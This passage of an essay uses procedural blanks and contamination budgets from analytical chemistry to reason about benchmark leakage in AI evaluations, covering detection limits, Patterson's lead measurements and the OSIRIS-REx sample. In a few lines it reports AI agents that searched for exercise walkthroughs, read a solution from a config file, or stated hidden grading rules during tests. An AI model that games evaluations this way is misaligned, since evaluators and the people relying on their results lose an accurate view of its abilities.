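# Procedural blanks from analytical chemistry as controls for benchmark contamination in AI capability evaluations

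## What a blank is, and what leaks into an AI benchmark

A procedural blank is a sample that contains none of the analyte, the substance a laboratory wants to measure, but goes through the whole measurement anyway. Whatever the instrument reads on it must have come from somewhere else, such as the acid, the glassware or the air of the room. Chemists run blanks because a nanogram (a billionth of a gram) of analyte from the sample gives the same signal as a nanogram from contamination, so they can't tell the two apart from a single reading. Laboratories also try to keep contamination out with clean rooms and with contamination budgets, which divide a total allowance among the possible sources, but they still need the blank to find out whether that worked.

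An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Language models learn from very large collections of text, much of it from the web, and benchmark questions turn up in that text, sometimes with the answers attached. Leakage is the presence of test questions, answers or close variants of them in a model's training data. Inflation is the part of a score that exists only because of leakage. A score can therefore mix remembered answers with worked-out ones. A scoring script marks both alike, and for most commercial models nobody outside the company can inspect the training data to see which is which.

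AI researchers have built controls for this under other names. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026), a method for auditing public benchmarks from outside, includes negative controls, a placebo check and a private control bank. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for traces of leakage in a model's internal activations, has a placebo baseline and a negative control. Neither paper mentions procedural blanks, so most of the mapping from chemistry to AI that follows is an interpretation of these designs.

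### Which blank catches what

Chemists use many kinds of blank, and each goes through a different part of the process from sampling in the field to measurement on an instrument. Eurachem's *Blanks in Method Validation* (2025), guidance from a European network for analytical chemistry, defines each kind. A technician checking a river for a pesticide, for example, might use several of them.

To make a field blank, a technician carries a capped container of pesticide-free water and a clean empty container to the river, then pours the water into the empty one at the riverbank, handling both exactly like real samples. The field blank measures contamination from every step between preparing the bottles and storing them back at the laboratory. The technician also carries a transport blank, which stays shut and so picks up only what gets in during carriage and storage. If the field blank reads high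 and the transport blank does not, the contamination entered at the riverbank. An equipment blank is rinse water from freshly cleaned sampling gear, and it shows residue from the previous site.

A procedural blank starts in the laboratory and goes through every step of the analysis without any sample material, usually with plain water in its place. It reveals contamination from reagents, sample tubes and any other part of the procedure. The narrower reagent blank contains only the mixture of solvents and reagents that would reach the detector, and shows what the chemicals alone contribute. Chemists also run pure solvent straight after a strong standard to see whether any of the standard has carried over into the next reading.

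None of these blanks contains river water. Chemists call everything in a sample besides the analyte the matrix, and it can produce or distort a signal. To check for this, they need a sample blank, also called a matrix blank, which is real sample material with no detectable analyte or a very low amount that the laboratory knows well. Eurachem's examples are urine without a particular drug and meat without hormone residues. If a compound in the meat produced a signal like the hormone's, a sample blank would show it but a procedural blank would not.

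The vocabulary of blanks is not fully settled. *Statistics in Analytical Chemistry*, an American Laboratory column by a statistician and a chemist, counts eight compound terms ending in "blank" in one committee's water-testing standards, some with several definitions. It reports that after more than 75 years the committee was still arguing about the meaning of "blank" on its own. The IUPAC Gold Book (2025), the international dictionary of chemical terms, defines *blank material* as containing "no, or as little as possible" of the analyte, so a blank may still contain some.

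### Subtracting a blank

Once there is a blank reading, the obvious step is to subtract it. Blank correction takes the blank's reading from the sample's reading and combines the uncertainties of both. Errors in two independent readings do not cancel when one subtracts the readings; their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add:

net = sample − blank

u(net)² = u(sample)² + u(blank)²

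Suppose a laboratory measures 12.0 ng in a sample, with a standard uncertainty of 0.5 ng, and 3.0 ng in the blank, with a standard uncertainty of 1.0 ng. The net amount is 9.0 ng, and its uncertainty is √(0.25 + 1.00), or about 1.1 ng. The corrected figure is less precise than the raw one, and because four fifths of its variance comes from the blank, measuring the sample with a better instrument would hardly help.

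A net amount of 9.0 ± 1.1 ng is clearly above zero. Smaller amounts are harder to tell from zero, and for a long time chemists had no common rule for doing so. In the 1960s Lloyd Currie, a chemist at the US standards bureau now called NIST, applied eight published methods of calculating a "detection limit" to one simple radioactivity measurement. NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination* reports that the largest answer was nearly 1000 times the smallest. Currie proposed a replacement that later became the international approach. *Nomenclature in evaluation of analytical methods, including detection and quantification capabilities* (Currie, 1995) sets it out in full.

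It starts from a simple model of the reading, y = B + Ax + e, where B is the blank, x the amount of analyte, A the signal per unit of analyte and e a random error. The chemist can report analyte that is absent or miss analyte that is present, and Currie's default allows a 5% chance of each mistake. Let σ be the standard deviation of the blank reading, and assume the errors are normally distributed with constant spread over the range in question. If each sample is paired with its own blank, subtracting the blank from a sample that contains no analyte gives a net result with standard deviation √2σ, because the two variances add. A normal variable lands more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean 5% of the time. The threshold for reporting a detection, called the critical level, is therefore 1.645 × √2σ, or 2.33σ.

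A true amount exactly at the critical level would give a reading below that level half the time. To be detected 19 times out of 20, the true amount has to be another 2.33σ higher, at about 4.65σ. This is the detection limit, the smallest true amount that a chemist can reliably distinguish from the blank. If the blank's standard deviation is 1.0 ng, the chemist reports a detection when the net reading exceeds 2.33 ng, and will detect true amounts of 4.65 ng or more at least 19 times out of 20.

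Averaging more blanks lowers the two factors. With ten blanks for each sample, they fall to about 1.73 and 3.45, and if the laboratory knows the blank's mean almost exactly, they fall to 1.645 and 3.29. They go no lower, because the contamination in the sample itself still varies by σ.

Currie warns against taking "not detected" to mean absent, and recommends always reporting the estimate and its uncertainty. In the example, a net reading of 2.0 ng is below the critical level, but a sample containing 4.3 ng would still read that low one time in twenty. An older convention used three standard deviations of the blank as both the threshold and the detection limit. It raises few false alarms (about 0.15%) but misses half the samples that contain exactly the limiting amount. AI audits that find no leakage need the same care, because a weak test can easily produce a null result.

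Estimating a standard deviation to within 10% takes about 50 blanks. Each has to go through the full procedure, since limits computed from the instrument alone are likely to be much too small. The formulas use only the scatter of the blanks, not their level. The American Laboratory column simulates two calibrations, one of which reads 20 units higher throughout, and gets the same detection limit of 3.15 for both. It adds that blanks that are high but consistent can yield an unrealistic limit, below the contamination itself. In a benchmark, a large inflation would be easy to subtract if it were the same everywhere, but a small, erratic one would be hard to subtract.

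### When no clean material exists

Phthalates, which manufacturers add to plastics to soften them, are so widespread that no phthalate-free sample material may exist. Methods that test food for hundreds of pesticides at once have a milder version of this problem, because a food free of all of them may be impossible to find. Eurachem offers several workarounds.

One way is to accept an imperfect blank and correct for the small amount of analyte it contains. The laboratory has to establish that amount independently, by repeated analysis, by a more sensitive method or by sending the material to another laboratory. Another way is to calibrate the instrument in clean solvent and multiply by a correction factor for the effect of the matrix. This works only if the response is linear both with and without the matrix and the relation between the two lines stays constant over time, so the laboratory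 has to keep checking the factor. A third way is to build a simulated blank. This works well for sea water, which a chemist can imitate by dissolving the right mineral salts in pure water.

If all of that fails, the chemist can use standard addition. She measures the sample, adds a known amount of the analyte (a spike) and measures again. From the rise, she calculates how much signal each nanogram produces in this particular material. Suppose the sample gives 30 units, and 180 units after a spike of 50 ng. Each nanogram then produces 3 units, so the sample seems to have held 10 ng.

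The Analytical Methods Committee's *Standard additions* (2009) explains that standard addition corrects only one of two matrix effects. A matrix can change the slope of the response, so that each nanogram produces more or less signal, which the method corrects. It can also add a constant background unrelated to the analyte, which the method does not correct. If 6 of the 30 units were background, the true amount was 8 ng, but the method still gives 10 ng. In AI, the counterpart of a spike is a set of test items that researchers deliberately train into a model. By the same logic, such an experiment shows how many points a leaked item adds to a score, but not how many items had already leaked.

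### What leaks, and how closely it has to match

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus, which produces a base model. In post-training, its developers tune the base model on instructions, example answers and tasks with rewards. Test items can enter the training data at either stage. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report of a family of open models, lists three routes: web pages that quote benchmark questions, synthetic training data generated from benchmark problems, and public datasets that include a benchmark's test portion.

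A model can also find answers during the test, which is a different problem from leakage into training. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, describes AI agents that searched the web for walkthroughs of a hacking exercise, and others that found a solution string in a configuration file because of how the evaluators happened to set up the environment. This can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model and so can't have leaked into its training. The equivalent in chemistry is contamination that enters when a sample is collected at the riverbank, which chemists check for with a different blank from the one they use for contaminated reagents.

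*When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Yu and Sakuma, 2026) defines three levels of leakage. Suppose a benchmark includes a word problem about Anna, who buys three boxes of twelve pencils. In exact contamination, the training data contain that problem. In semantic-level contamination, they contain a rewording with the same meaning, such as a translation. In domain-level contamination, they contain other problems from the same distribution as the test, as when someone splits a benchmark at random, trains on one half and tests on the other.

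Researchers disagree about whether the last of these counts as contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a survey of recent models, classifies it separately as benchmaxxing, in which the developer tunes a model toward a benchmark, with similar examples or the right answer format, but doesn't train it on the test items. *DCR* (2025) defines contamination much more broadly. The semantic level of its four-level scheme covers closely related content, and its example is a benchmark sentence that names the 47th US president and a training text that says who lost the 2024 election. By that definition, training on a good newspaper archive would contaminate most tests of general knowledge.

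The dispute is about what the analyte is. Practice on other arithmetic problems is just learning if the evaluator wants to know whether a model can do school arithmetic, but it distorts the measurement if the evaluator wants to know how the model handles unfamiliar problems. The distortion can be large. When Chai and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on leaked same-distribution items, its accuracy rose only from 0.41 to 0.48 on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, but from 0.27 to 0.86 on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions. Fine-tuning on exact copies raised the two scores to 0.89 and 0.98, respectively.

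Leakage is common in current models and very uneven. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* measured it by giving four public base models a few solved examples and one test question, then letting each model keep writing after it had answered. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test, in order, with the official answers. One copied a typo from the original. The paper counted an item as leaked only if the output contained the complete question, its options or context, and the reference answer, and none of these were in the input. It then recomputed each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked item marked wrong.

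| Base model | HumanEval (coding) items leaked | GSM8K (arithmetic) items leaked | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. The table above omits WinoGrande, a test made up of pairs of nearly identical sentences. On this test, the procedure registers 12.6% to 14.4% of items as leaked for all four models. A model that has just read one sentence of a pair may reproduce the other without having seen it, so the team leaves these matches unmarked. In a laboratory, this would be a nonzero blank, because the procedure gives a reading where there may be nothing to find.

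### Exposure is not inflation

A list of leaked items records exposure, but a reader of the score needs to know the inflation, which can differ from exposure. Inflation is the contaminated model's score minus the score the same model would have had if none of the leaked items had been in its training data. Outside an experiment, there is no such uncontaminated version to compare against. Singh (2026) notes in *LeakScale* that an item may appear in training without changing what a model does, and that a small benchmark-specific association may change its answers without leaving any text that a search could match.

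There is evidence that the effect of exposure to benchmark answers can fade. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a training run into which the researchers inserted answers from seven benchmarks. The effect on accuracy shrank as training went on, although it was still statistically significant for items that had appeared 144 times. Similarly, Currie notes that contamination from an early step of a chemical analysis shrinks with each later step that recovers only part of the material. A chemist who adds up the contamination from each step without allowing for those losses will therefore overstate the total.

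Marking leaked items wrong, as in the table, does not measure inflation either. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100 to 3.66 under that rule, but the model could surely have solved some of the leaked problems without the leak. The 96-point drop is the most that the detected leaks could have added. Leaks that the strict matching rule missed, such as paraphrases, could have added more. The adjusted score is therefore a lower bound on the clean score only if the search found every leak, which is hard to achieve. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, concludes that no single detection method covers all types of contamination, and that tests using only a model's answers have to separate exposure from the ordinary difficulty of the questions.

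### Why a safety decision needs both bounds

Capability evaluations test what a model can do, and governments and companies act on the results. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft US guidance in January 2026, calls automated benchmarks "a common measurement instrument", and CAISI hopes that sound practice will inform decisions about buying and deploying AI. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Leakage most directly damages internal and external validity.

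Leakage mostly pushes scores on public benchmarks up, but other errors can push them down, so a score is neither an upper nor a lower bound on a model's ability. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) gives the common advice to treat such a score as an upper bound, which is sensible if leakage is the only source of error. But the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model may have abilities it does not show under default settings, so an evaluator who uses poor prompts will underestimate it.

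Even with perfect prompting, an estimate of inflation would need both a lower and an upper bound to serve different decisions, because the more dangerous error depends on the decision. When the question is whether a model could help an amateur write malware, the dangerous error is to underestimate the model, and an auditor who subtracts too much for leakage will do that. If a hospital wants to rely on the same model to find weaknesses in its own network, subtracting too little is more dangerous because it overestimates what the model can do.

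Chemistry has a method for deciding how tight those bounds must be. Currie imagines a system that predicts earthquakes from traces of radon gas. The designers first decide how large an undetected earthquake society could accept, then calculate how much radon such an earthquake would release, and then check whether the instrument's detection limit is below that amount. An AI evaluator could similarly decide how many points of score inflation would change the decision, then check whether the control could detect that many.

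### Four conditions

The comparison between a laboratory blank and a control for leakage depends on four conditions. The blank must lack the analyte and go through the same procedure as the sample. Contamination must add to the signal and be stable between blank and sample. Phthalate analysis shows that even a well-run laboratory can fail to produce a blank free of the analyte. In AI evaluations, each condition is hard to meet for a different reason.

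Absence of the analyte is confusing in AI, because there are two candidates for the analyte. If it is capability, then a true blank is a question that no amount of capability could answer, so that only a model with the answer in its training data does better than chance. A question that nobody has ever published is the opposite: skill helps, and leakage cannot. It works as a blank only if the auditor turns the measurement round and treats the effect of leakage as the thing to be measured. This is what Opoku and Banahene do. They take a model's accuracy on the published wording of a question minus its accuracy on fresh rewrites, which is the public-form advantage, and split it into two parts:

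public-form advantage = part due to exposure + ordinary form gap

The ordinary form gap arises because a rewrite can be slightly harder or clumsier than the original, even for a model that has seen neither. A control bank of never-published items, scored in the same way, serves as a sample blank by estimating that gap.

A blank has to go through an identical procedure because small differences matter. The American Laboratory column compares two blanks for a laboratory that mixes its calibration standards with purified water. One is water straight from the tap, and the other is water that has been poured and shaken just as a real standard would be. The tap water typically reads lower because the other blank has picked up chloride and nitrite from the air. For a benchmark, the same procedure means the same prompt, answer format and scoring. It should also mean the same training, since that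 is where leakage happens. A control question written after the model was finished has not been through training, so it resembles the water straight from the tap. Only items that researchers place in the training data beforehand go through the whole procedure.

Additivity almost certainly fails for test scores. Let p be the share of questions that a model would solve without leakage, L the share that leaked, and r the chance that it recalls a leaked answer it could not have worked out. If these are independent, the score is p + L × r × (1 − p), so leakage inflates a weaker model's score more. With half the questions leaked and r at 0.8, a model with no skill gains 40 points, while a model that would have scored 90 gains 4. An auditor who measured the 40 points on unanswerable questions and subtracted them from the strong model's 94 would report 54 instead of 90. In the terms of the Analytical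 Methods Committee, leakage changes the slope as well as the background, and the auditor cannot separate the two effects with a reading at a single level.

Laboratory blanks also change over time, though more slowly. In *Comparison of detection limits*, Foreman, Williams and colleagues (2021) compared several ways of setting limits for water tests at the US Geological Survey, some of them with more than 100 blanks. They found that the limits depend on the procedure and drift over time, and they suggest treating a detection limit as a range. For the same reason, Currie advises against reusing one old estimate of the blank, which can introduce an error as large as the detection limit.

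The jumps between AI models are larger. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that in 23% of its attempts at one benchmark, the coding agent Kimi K3.1 stated hidden grading rules it had never received, which its immediate predecessor never did. Leakage also varies between questions. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data than hard ones, which specialists write and fewer websites copy, so a control bank harder than the benchmark will behave differently from it. Opoku and Banahene deal with the form gap by assuming a transport radius, the largest difference they allow between how the control bank and the benchmark behave without leakage. The radius widens their interval by a stated amount on each side. Nobody can measure the radius directly, because doing so would require the model's clean twin.

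## Lead measurements and an asteroid sample: clean rooms, blanks and contamination budgets

Chemists have sometimes met these conditions well enough to trust extremely small readings. The American geochemist Clair Patterson did so for lead in the 1950s, and a NASA team did so for amino acids on a spacecraft about sixty years later.

### Lead that should not have been there

In 1948 Patterson, then a graduate student at the University of Chicago, began trying to measure the lead in zircon, a mineral that forms crystals about the size of a pinhead in granite. A new zircon crystal contains uranium but no lead. The uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so the ratio of the two gives the crystal's age. The amounts of lead were about 1,000 times smaller than anyone had analyzed before.

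Patterson's supervisor, Harrison Brown, supplied a granite of known age. A fellow student, George Tilton, measured the uranium in its zircon, and from that and the age they could calculate how much lead the zircon should contain. Patterson kept finding more. In *Clair C. Patterson* (Patterson, 1995), an interview given a few months before his death, he recalled tracing the extra lead to "everything that I was using that came from industry". The zircon contained lead, so it was not a blank, but it exposed the contamination because the students knew from other evidence how much lead to expect. AI evaluators seldom have independent evidence of what a model's score should be.

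Finding the sources of contamination took years, because measuring the lead in a suspect material added more lead to it. Patterson used simultaneous equations to separate the lead already in the material from the lead added by the procedure. Suppose 10 ml of acid, taken through the whole procedure, gives a reading of 7 ng, and 20 ml gives 11 ng. The extra 10 ml added 4 ng, so the acid contributes 0.4 ng per ml and everything else contributes 3 ng.

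Lead contamination came from the air, reagents, vessels and people. Tilton's memoir of his colleague, *Clair Cameron Patterson*, describes the Chicago laboratory as very dusty, with no filtered air, Teflon containers, or equipment for purifying liquids by distilling them below their boiling point. According to Caltech, where Patterson worked from 1952, he redistilled his reagents because he did not trust the purity of commercial ones. He compared people to Pigpen, the comic-strip boy who walks around in a cloud of dirt, and said the lead in a visitor's hair would contaminate his whole laboratory.

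Patterson started in a dusty laboratory and later built a clean room because of what he had found. In the dusty laboratory, he reduced his blanks to about 0.1 microgram (100 ng) of lead. Tilton calls this very impressive for the time, but it is about as much lead as a whole sample commonly contains today. Other researchers then found a way to cut the contamination by another factor of 100, and Patterson adopted it at Caltech. If his whole blank fell by that factor, it came to about 1 ng.

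That was low enough for him to date the Earth, as he had wanted to do all along. In 1953 he measured the lead in an iron meteorite and calculated an age of 4.5 billion years, which he later refined to 4.55 billion. The usual estimate had been 3.3 billion.

Patterson later dated stony meteorites using the proportions of lead's isotopes (atoms of one element with different masses). Two of the meteorites contained lead much like modern lead on Earth, so even with a low blank, it could have been contamination. A third fitted the same age but had isotope ratios unlike those of any rock on Earth, and no amount of terrestrial lead could have produced that result.

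### Fresh tuna and canned tuna

Contamination can also hide a real difference by raising the baseline. In the 1960s most experts believed that industry had no more than doubled the lead in the environment. Patterson argued that their figures for natural lead were far too high, because the analysts had underestimated their blanks and counted laboratory lead as natural.

US fisheries laboratories had reported 400 ng of lead per gram in fresh albacore tuna muscle and 700 in canned, so canning appeared to less than double the lead. In 1980 Dorothy Settle and Patterson, at Caltech, reported 0.3 ng per gram in fresh muscle and 1,400 in canned. The cans had lead solder in their seams, and by these figures canning had multiplied the lead by more than 4,000. Settle and Patterson say in *Lead in Albacore* that the pollution went undiscovered for decades "because of analytical error".

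An exchange of samples helps to locate the error. A fisheries laboratory found 20 ng of lead per gram in fresh muscle that Caltech had prepared. If the fish were comparable, about that much got in during the fisheries laboratory's analysis, and most of the other 380 ng per gram during earlier handling. This is like comparing a field blank with a transport blank. Patterson and Settle had addressed "orders of magnitude errors" from both sample collecting and analysis at a 1974 symposium, whose proceedings appeared as LaFleur's *Accuracy in Trace Analysis* (1976).

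Contamination does not explain the figure for canned fish, though, because the fisheries laboratories measured less lead than Caltech did, and contamination would have raised their readings. They may have tested different cans or lost some lead during analysis.

In 1979 Patterson told a federal regulator that its laboratory could not measure lead in tuna correctly, because its blanks were too high for anything below 1,000 ng per gram. When asked which other laboratories agreed with his results, he replied that scientific matters are not decided by majority vote. Laboratories with the same kind of contamination can agree and all be wrong.

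His own group's blanks were not perfect either. By 1970 the group had found that modern snow in Greenland contained over 100 times as much lead as preindustrial snow, and that the increase in Antarctica was about ten times smaller. Tilton reports that later work with better blanks reduced the Antarctic increase to a factor of two.

### Subtracting the same blank twice

A very low reading can also mean that the analyst lost some of the lead. Isotope dilution guards against this. Suppose the lead in a sample has two atoms of lead-208 for every atom of lead-206. The chemist adds a spike of 100 units of pure lead-206, mixes thoroughly, and then finds equal numbers of the two isotopes. The sample must have held 100 units of lead-206 and 200 of lead-208, because no other amount would make the numbers equal. If half of the mixture spills after mixing, the ratio stays the same, so the chemist still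 calculates the correct amount.

The method does not correct for lead added during the procedure. Ordinary lead from the acid shifts the ratio exactly as more lead in the sample would. Chemists therefore usually measure a procedural blank separately and subtract it from the result.

Pramann and Rienitz (2026), in *Blank correction in IDMS*, show that this can make a good result worse. They work at Germany's national measurement institute and use a double form of isotope dilution. Besides the mixture of sample and spike, they prepare a mixture of the same spike with a reference material whose lead content they know, and use it to calibrate the spike. Both mixtures go through the same acids and the same oven together, so both pick up the same blank. Let x be the lead in the sample, z the lead in the reference and b the blank. In simplified form, the method then gives

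estimate = (x + b) × z / (z + b)

If the chemist makes z equal to x, which is called exact matching, the blank cancels out regardless of its size. With 100 ng in both and a blank of 5.7 ng, the estimate is 105.7 × 100 / 105.7, or 100 ng. A chemist who then subtracts the blank will report 94.3 ng.

Pramann and Rienitz simulated this for lead in rice flour, starting from a value confirmed by a comparison between laboratories. The extra subtraction made the result between 0.57% and 14% too low, depending on the size of the blank, while the stated uncertainty was 2.1%. They think the mistake went unnoticed in the past because the blanks were small, which kept the error within the uncertainty.

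Never subtracting the blank would be just as wrong. If the reference mixture skips the preparation steps, it may pick up only a tenth of the sample's blank. Leaving the blank in then makes the result about 5% too high, while subtracting it makes the result only about 0.5% too low. Even if the sample and reference go through the same steps, they also need to contain the same amount of lead. If the reference holds half as much as the sample, the uncorrected result is about 5% too low. A chemist therefore has to know how much of the blank's effect the comparison has already removed before deciding what to subtract.

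An AI evaluator can make the same mistake when comparing a model's accuracy on published questions with its accuracy on fresh rewrites. Practice on similar problems raises both scores, and if it raises them equally, its effect cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Subtracting a separate estimate of that effect as well would then understate the leakage.

### How clean is clean enough

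NASA launched the OSIRIS-REx spacecraft in September 2016 to collect at least 60 g of loose material from the asteroid Bennu and bring it back in 2023. Asteroids like Bennu may have supplied the early Earth with amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. But skin, breath and nylon also leave amino acids on surfaces, so the mission needed a way to tell which amino acids in the sample had come from Bennu.

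*OSIRIS-REx Contamination Control Strategy and Implementation* (Dworkin, Adelman and colleagues, 2017) explains how the team set its contamination limits. The mission had promised a "pristine" sample, which the team took to mean that no foreign material would be present in amounts that hampered the analysis. As its standard, the team used a recommendation that measurements be accurate to within 30%. This is close to Currie's approach with radon and earthquakes, which also starts from the purpose of the measurement.

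The contamination limit implied by the accuracy target depended on Bennu's composition. The surfaces touching the sample could carry 200 ng of amino acids per square centimeter if Bennu resembled Murchison, a meteorite rich in amino acids, but only 1.4 ng if it resembled Yamato 980115, a much poorer one. A guideline for Mars missions implied 0.03 ng, which the team could neither achieve nor check quickly. The team needed quick checks because the spacecraft had a 39-day launch period and missing it would have meant waiting a year.

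The team settled on a limit of 180 ng/cm², based on the most contaminated foil studied from Stardust, an earlier mission that collected comet dust, where researchers had still identified an amino acid from the comet by its carbon isotopes. That limit would have been far too loose for an asteroid like Yamato 980115. But nearly all the contamination on the foil came from nylon, so the team banned nylon and expected to end up far below the limit.

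To relate a limit on metal surfaces to the sample, the team assumed the worst case, in which everything on the inside of the sampling head ended up in 60 g of asteroid material. With an area of about 1,920 cm², the limit works out as

180 × 1,920 / 60 = 5,760 ng per gram of sample

The real transfer was probably much smaller. When the engineers coated a test head with 1 mg of an amino acid, filled it with imitation asteroid soil and shook it for a minute, about 0.00005% of the coating moved into the soil. An earlier test with sand had found 0.1%, perhaps because the sand was damp. Assuming complete transfer therefore gives an upper bound on what reaches the sample. The amount on the metal differs from the amount that reaches the sample, much as a model's exposure to benchmark items differs from the inflation of its score.

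The budget also had separate limits for particles and for thin films of residue. To add the two together, the team expressed both as amounts of carbon, treating every particle as graphite. The table below gives the amounts on the main surfaces near the sample, in ng/cm².

| Surface | Carbon in particles | Carbon in films | Total carbon | Amino acids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 34 | 500 | 534 | 180 |
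| Return capsule | 323 | 180 | 503 | 13.1 |
| Launch container | 34 | 100 | 134 | 2.32 |
| Sampling head | 61 | 220 | 281 | 0.96 |

The return capsule had almost ten times the allowed carbon in particles because it went through more mechanical testing than planned. It had less film contamination than allowed, so the total was still under budget. Offsetting one with the other is reasonable only if both kinds of contamination do the same harm. The team also checked individual elements, because a surface with 100 ng/cm² of tin particles would pass the particle limit but exceed the mission's tin limit by a factor of almost 200.

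The team divided the budget for hydrazine, the thruster fuel, by phase of flight. It set the limit at 180 ng/cm² by analogy with amino acids. It calculated that the approach and two rehearsals would deposit less than 2 ng/cm² and the collection about 118 ng/cm². If the first attempt failed and left the head dusty, a second could raise the total to nearly 400 ng/cm². The team decided in advance to waive the limit in that case, since a contaminated sample was better than none.

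### Keeping it out and knowing what got in

Dworkin and colleagues distinguish contamination control from contamination knowledge. Control means keeping foreign material out and checking surfaces against limits, with tests quick enough not to delay construction. Contamination knowledge is a record of what got in anyway, made with slower, more open-ended analyses that could find substances nobody had thought to set limits for.

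The team tested its cleaning methods on steel screws, with an empty baked glass vial as the procedural blank. A screw that someone had breathed on carried 252 ng/cm² of amino acids, which was above the limit, and washing reduced this to about 2. Some of the worst sources of contamination were standard clean-room supplies. A nylon bag released 38,000 ng of amino acids per gram, compared with 0.015 for aluminum foil. Nylon was so common in the clean rooms and the rocket that the team could not remove all of it and had to cover some instead.

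For contamination knowledge, the team placed witness plates near the spacecraft. These are clean pieces of silicon and aluminum that collect whatever settles on them. Over about a year and a half, the team collected 128 pieces, analyzed a quarter of them and stored the rest for later comparison with the asteroid sample. It also archived 395 items from the spacecraft and its surroundings, including glues, lubricants, gloves and tape. If a strange compound turned up in the sample, a chemist could test the suspected source directly.

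Analysts found a single 16-micrometer-long particle of brass containing lead on a plate from the summer of 2015. Lead mattered because scientists use it to date rocks, as Patterson had. The engineers checked their drawings, found a brass screw next to the plate and removed it. Gaps in the rules led to other surprises. For example, the scientists had not prohibited amorphous silica, which is of interest in asteroids, because they did not know that spacecraft builders used it.

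Nobody could clean or test the spacecraft after launch, so it carried witness plates of aluminum and sapphire. A plate that faces both the spacecraft and the sample is of little use, because an amino acid on it could have come from either. The ideal design had one plate open until the moment of collection (α), another open during collection (β) and a third open beside the stored sample (γ), with the contamination given by α − β + γ. But the plates had no motors, and their covers moved only when other parts of the spacecraft did, which left gaps in the record. The team filled these gaps with plates that stayed open throughout.

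When the capsule came back, researchers analyzed a sapphire plate from the sampling head. *OSIRIS-REx Returned a Pristine Sample of Asteroid Bennu* (2026) reports 0.48 ± 0.17 ng/cm² of amino acids on the plate, with the small amounts on control pieces subtracted. By the team's worst-case rule, this comes to about 15 ng per gram of sample, compared with about 21,000 ng per gram in the Murchison meteorite.

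The paper also compares the amino acids on the plate with those that Glavin, Dworkin and colleagues found in Bennu material. The two mixes do not resemble each other, so this kind of contamination cannot be the main source of the amino acids in the sample. It could still have added a little to the compounds found in both, and for those the bound of 15 ng per gram is more useful.

Plates from before the launch had a higher total amount of amino acids, mostly glycine, while the flight plate had aspartic acid, serine and threonine. Evaporation in space could explain the flight plate's lower total but not its different mix, and the cause is unclear according to the paper.

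### Blanks they could repeat

Both projects could repeat their blanks and fix the problems the blanks revealed. Patterson could purify an acid and measure again. The OSIRIS-REx team put out new witness plates every month, and once left a plate out for three months alongside three successive one-month plates. The comparison confirmed that amino acids built up in proportion to time, so the monthly amounts could be added together.

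Using several blanks also protected the team from being misled by a bad one. Before storing anything in its archive cabinet, the team left eight foils inside for periods from one day to a year. Someone contaminated the one-day foil while handling it. If that had been the only blank, the cabinet might have looked dirty. The other seven had between 0.05 and 0.8 ng/cm² of amino acids, and the foil left longest had the least, so amino acids were not accumulating.

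An AI developer has similar control over its own training data, although repeating a full training run costs far more than putting out another piece of foil. An outside auditor can write new questions and repeat the scoring many times, but cannot remove a suspected source from the training data and retrain the model.

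## Bacterial DNA in nearly sterile samples: when blanks were missing or misled

Microbiologists can also repeat their blanks cheaply, but some of their prominent results have still turned out to be contamination or worse. The problem arises in samples with very few bacteria, such as blood, lung fluid or tumors. To find out which bacteria are present, researchers extract all the DNA from a sample, sequence it in short pieces called reads, and match the reads to known species. The extraction kits contain traces of bacterial DNA, much of it from species that live in soil and water. These traces hardly matter in stool, which is full of bacteria, but they can make up most of the reads in a nearly sterile sample.

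### Diluting a pure culture

Salter, Cox and colleagues (2014), in *Reagent and laboratory contamination can critically impact sequence-based microbiome analyses*, measured the effect with a pure culture of *Salmonella bongori*, a species they had never seen as a contaminant. They diluted it tenfold five times, which reduced the cells in each extraction from about 100 million to about 1,000. Like Patterson with his zircon, they knew what they should find, so any other species had to be contamination.

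Three British institutes extracted DNA from the same dilutions, using different production lots of one kit. They used PCR (a reaction that roughly doubles the DNA in each cycle) to copy the 16S rRNA gene, which all bacteria carry, and sequenced the copies. The undiluted culture gave only *S. bongori*. The share of other species grew with each dilution, and by the fifth they dominated the results at all three sites. The effect was strongest after 40 cycles of PCR. It still occurred with 20 cycles, which left so little DNA in the most dilute samples that they were hard to sequence.

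Contamination took over because the background stayed roughly constant while the sample was diluted. The number of gene copies should have fallen tenfold with every dilution, but after the first few it leveled off at about 500 per microliter. If a sample contributes *s* copies and the background is *b*, contamination makes up *b*/(*s* + *b*) of the total. With a background of 500, that is 0.1% when the sample contributes 500,000 copies, half when it contributes 500, and 91% when it contributes 50. Whether a kit is clean enough for a study therefore depends on how much DNA the samples contain.

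Salter and colleagues then repeated the test with shotgun sequencing, which reads all the DNA rather than copies of one gene. They used kits from four manufacturers in one laboratory. By the fourth dilution, at about 10,000 cells, contamination was dominant. The mix of species differed between kits (one kit gave too few reads to tell), which suggests that the contamination came from the kits rather than the laboratory air.

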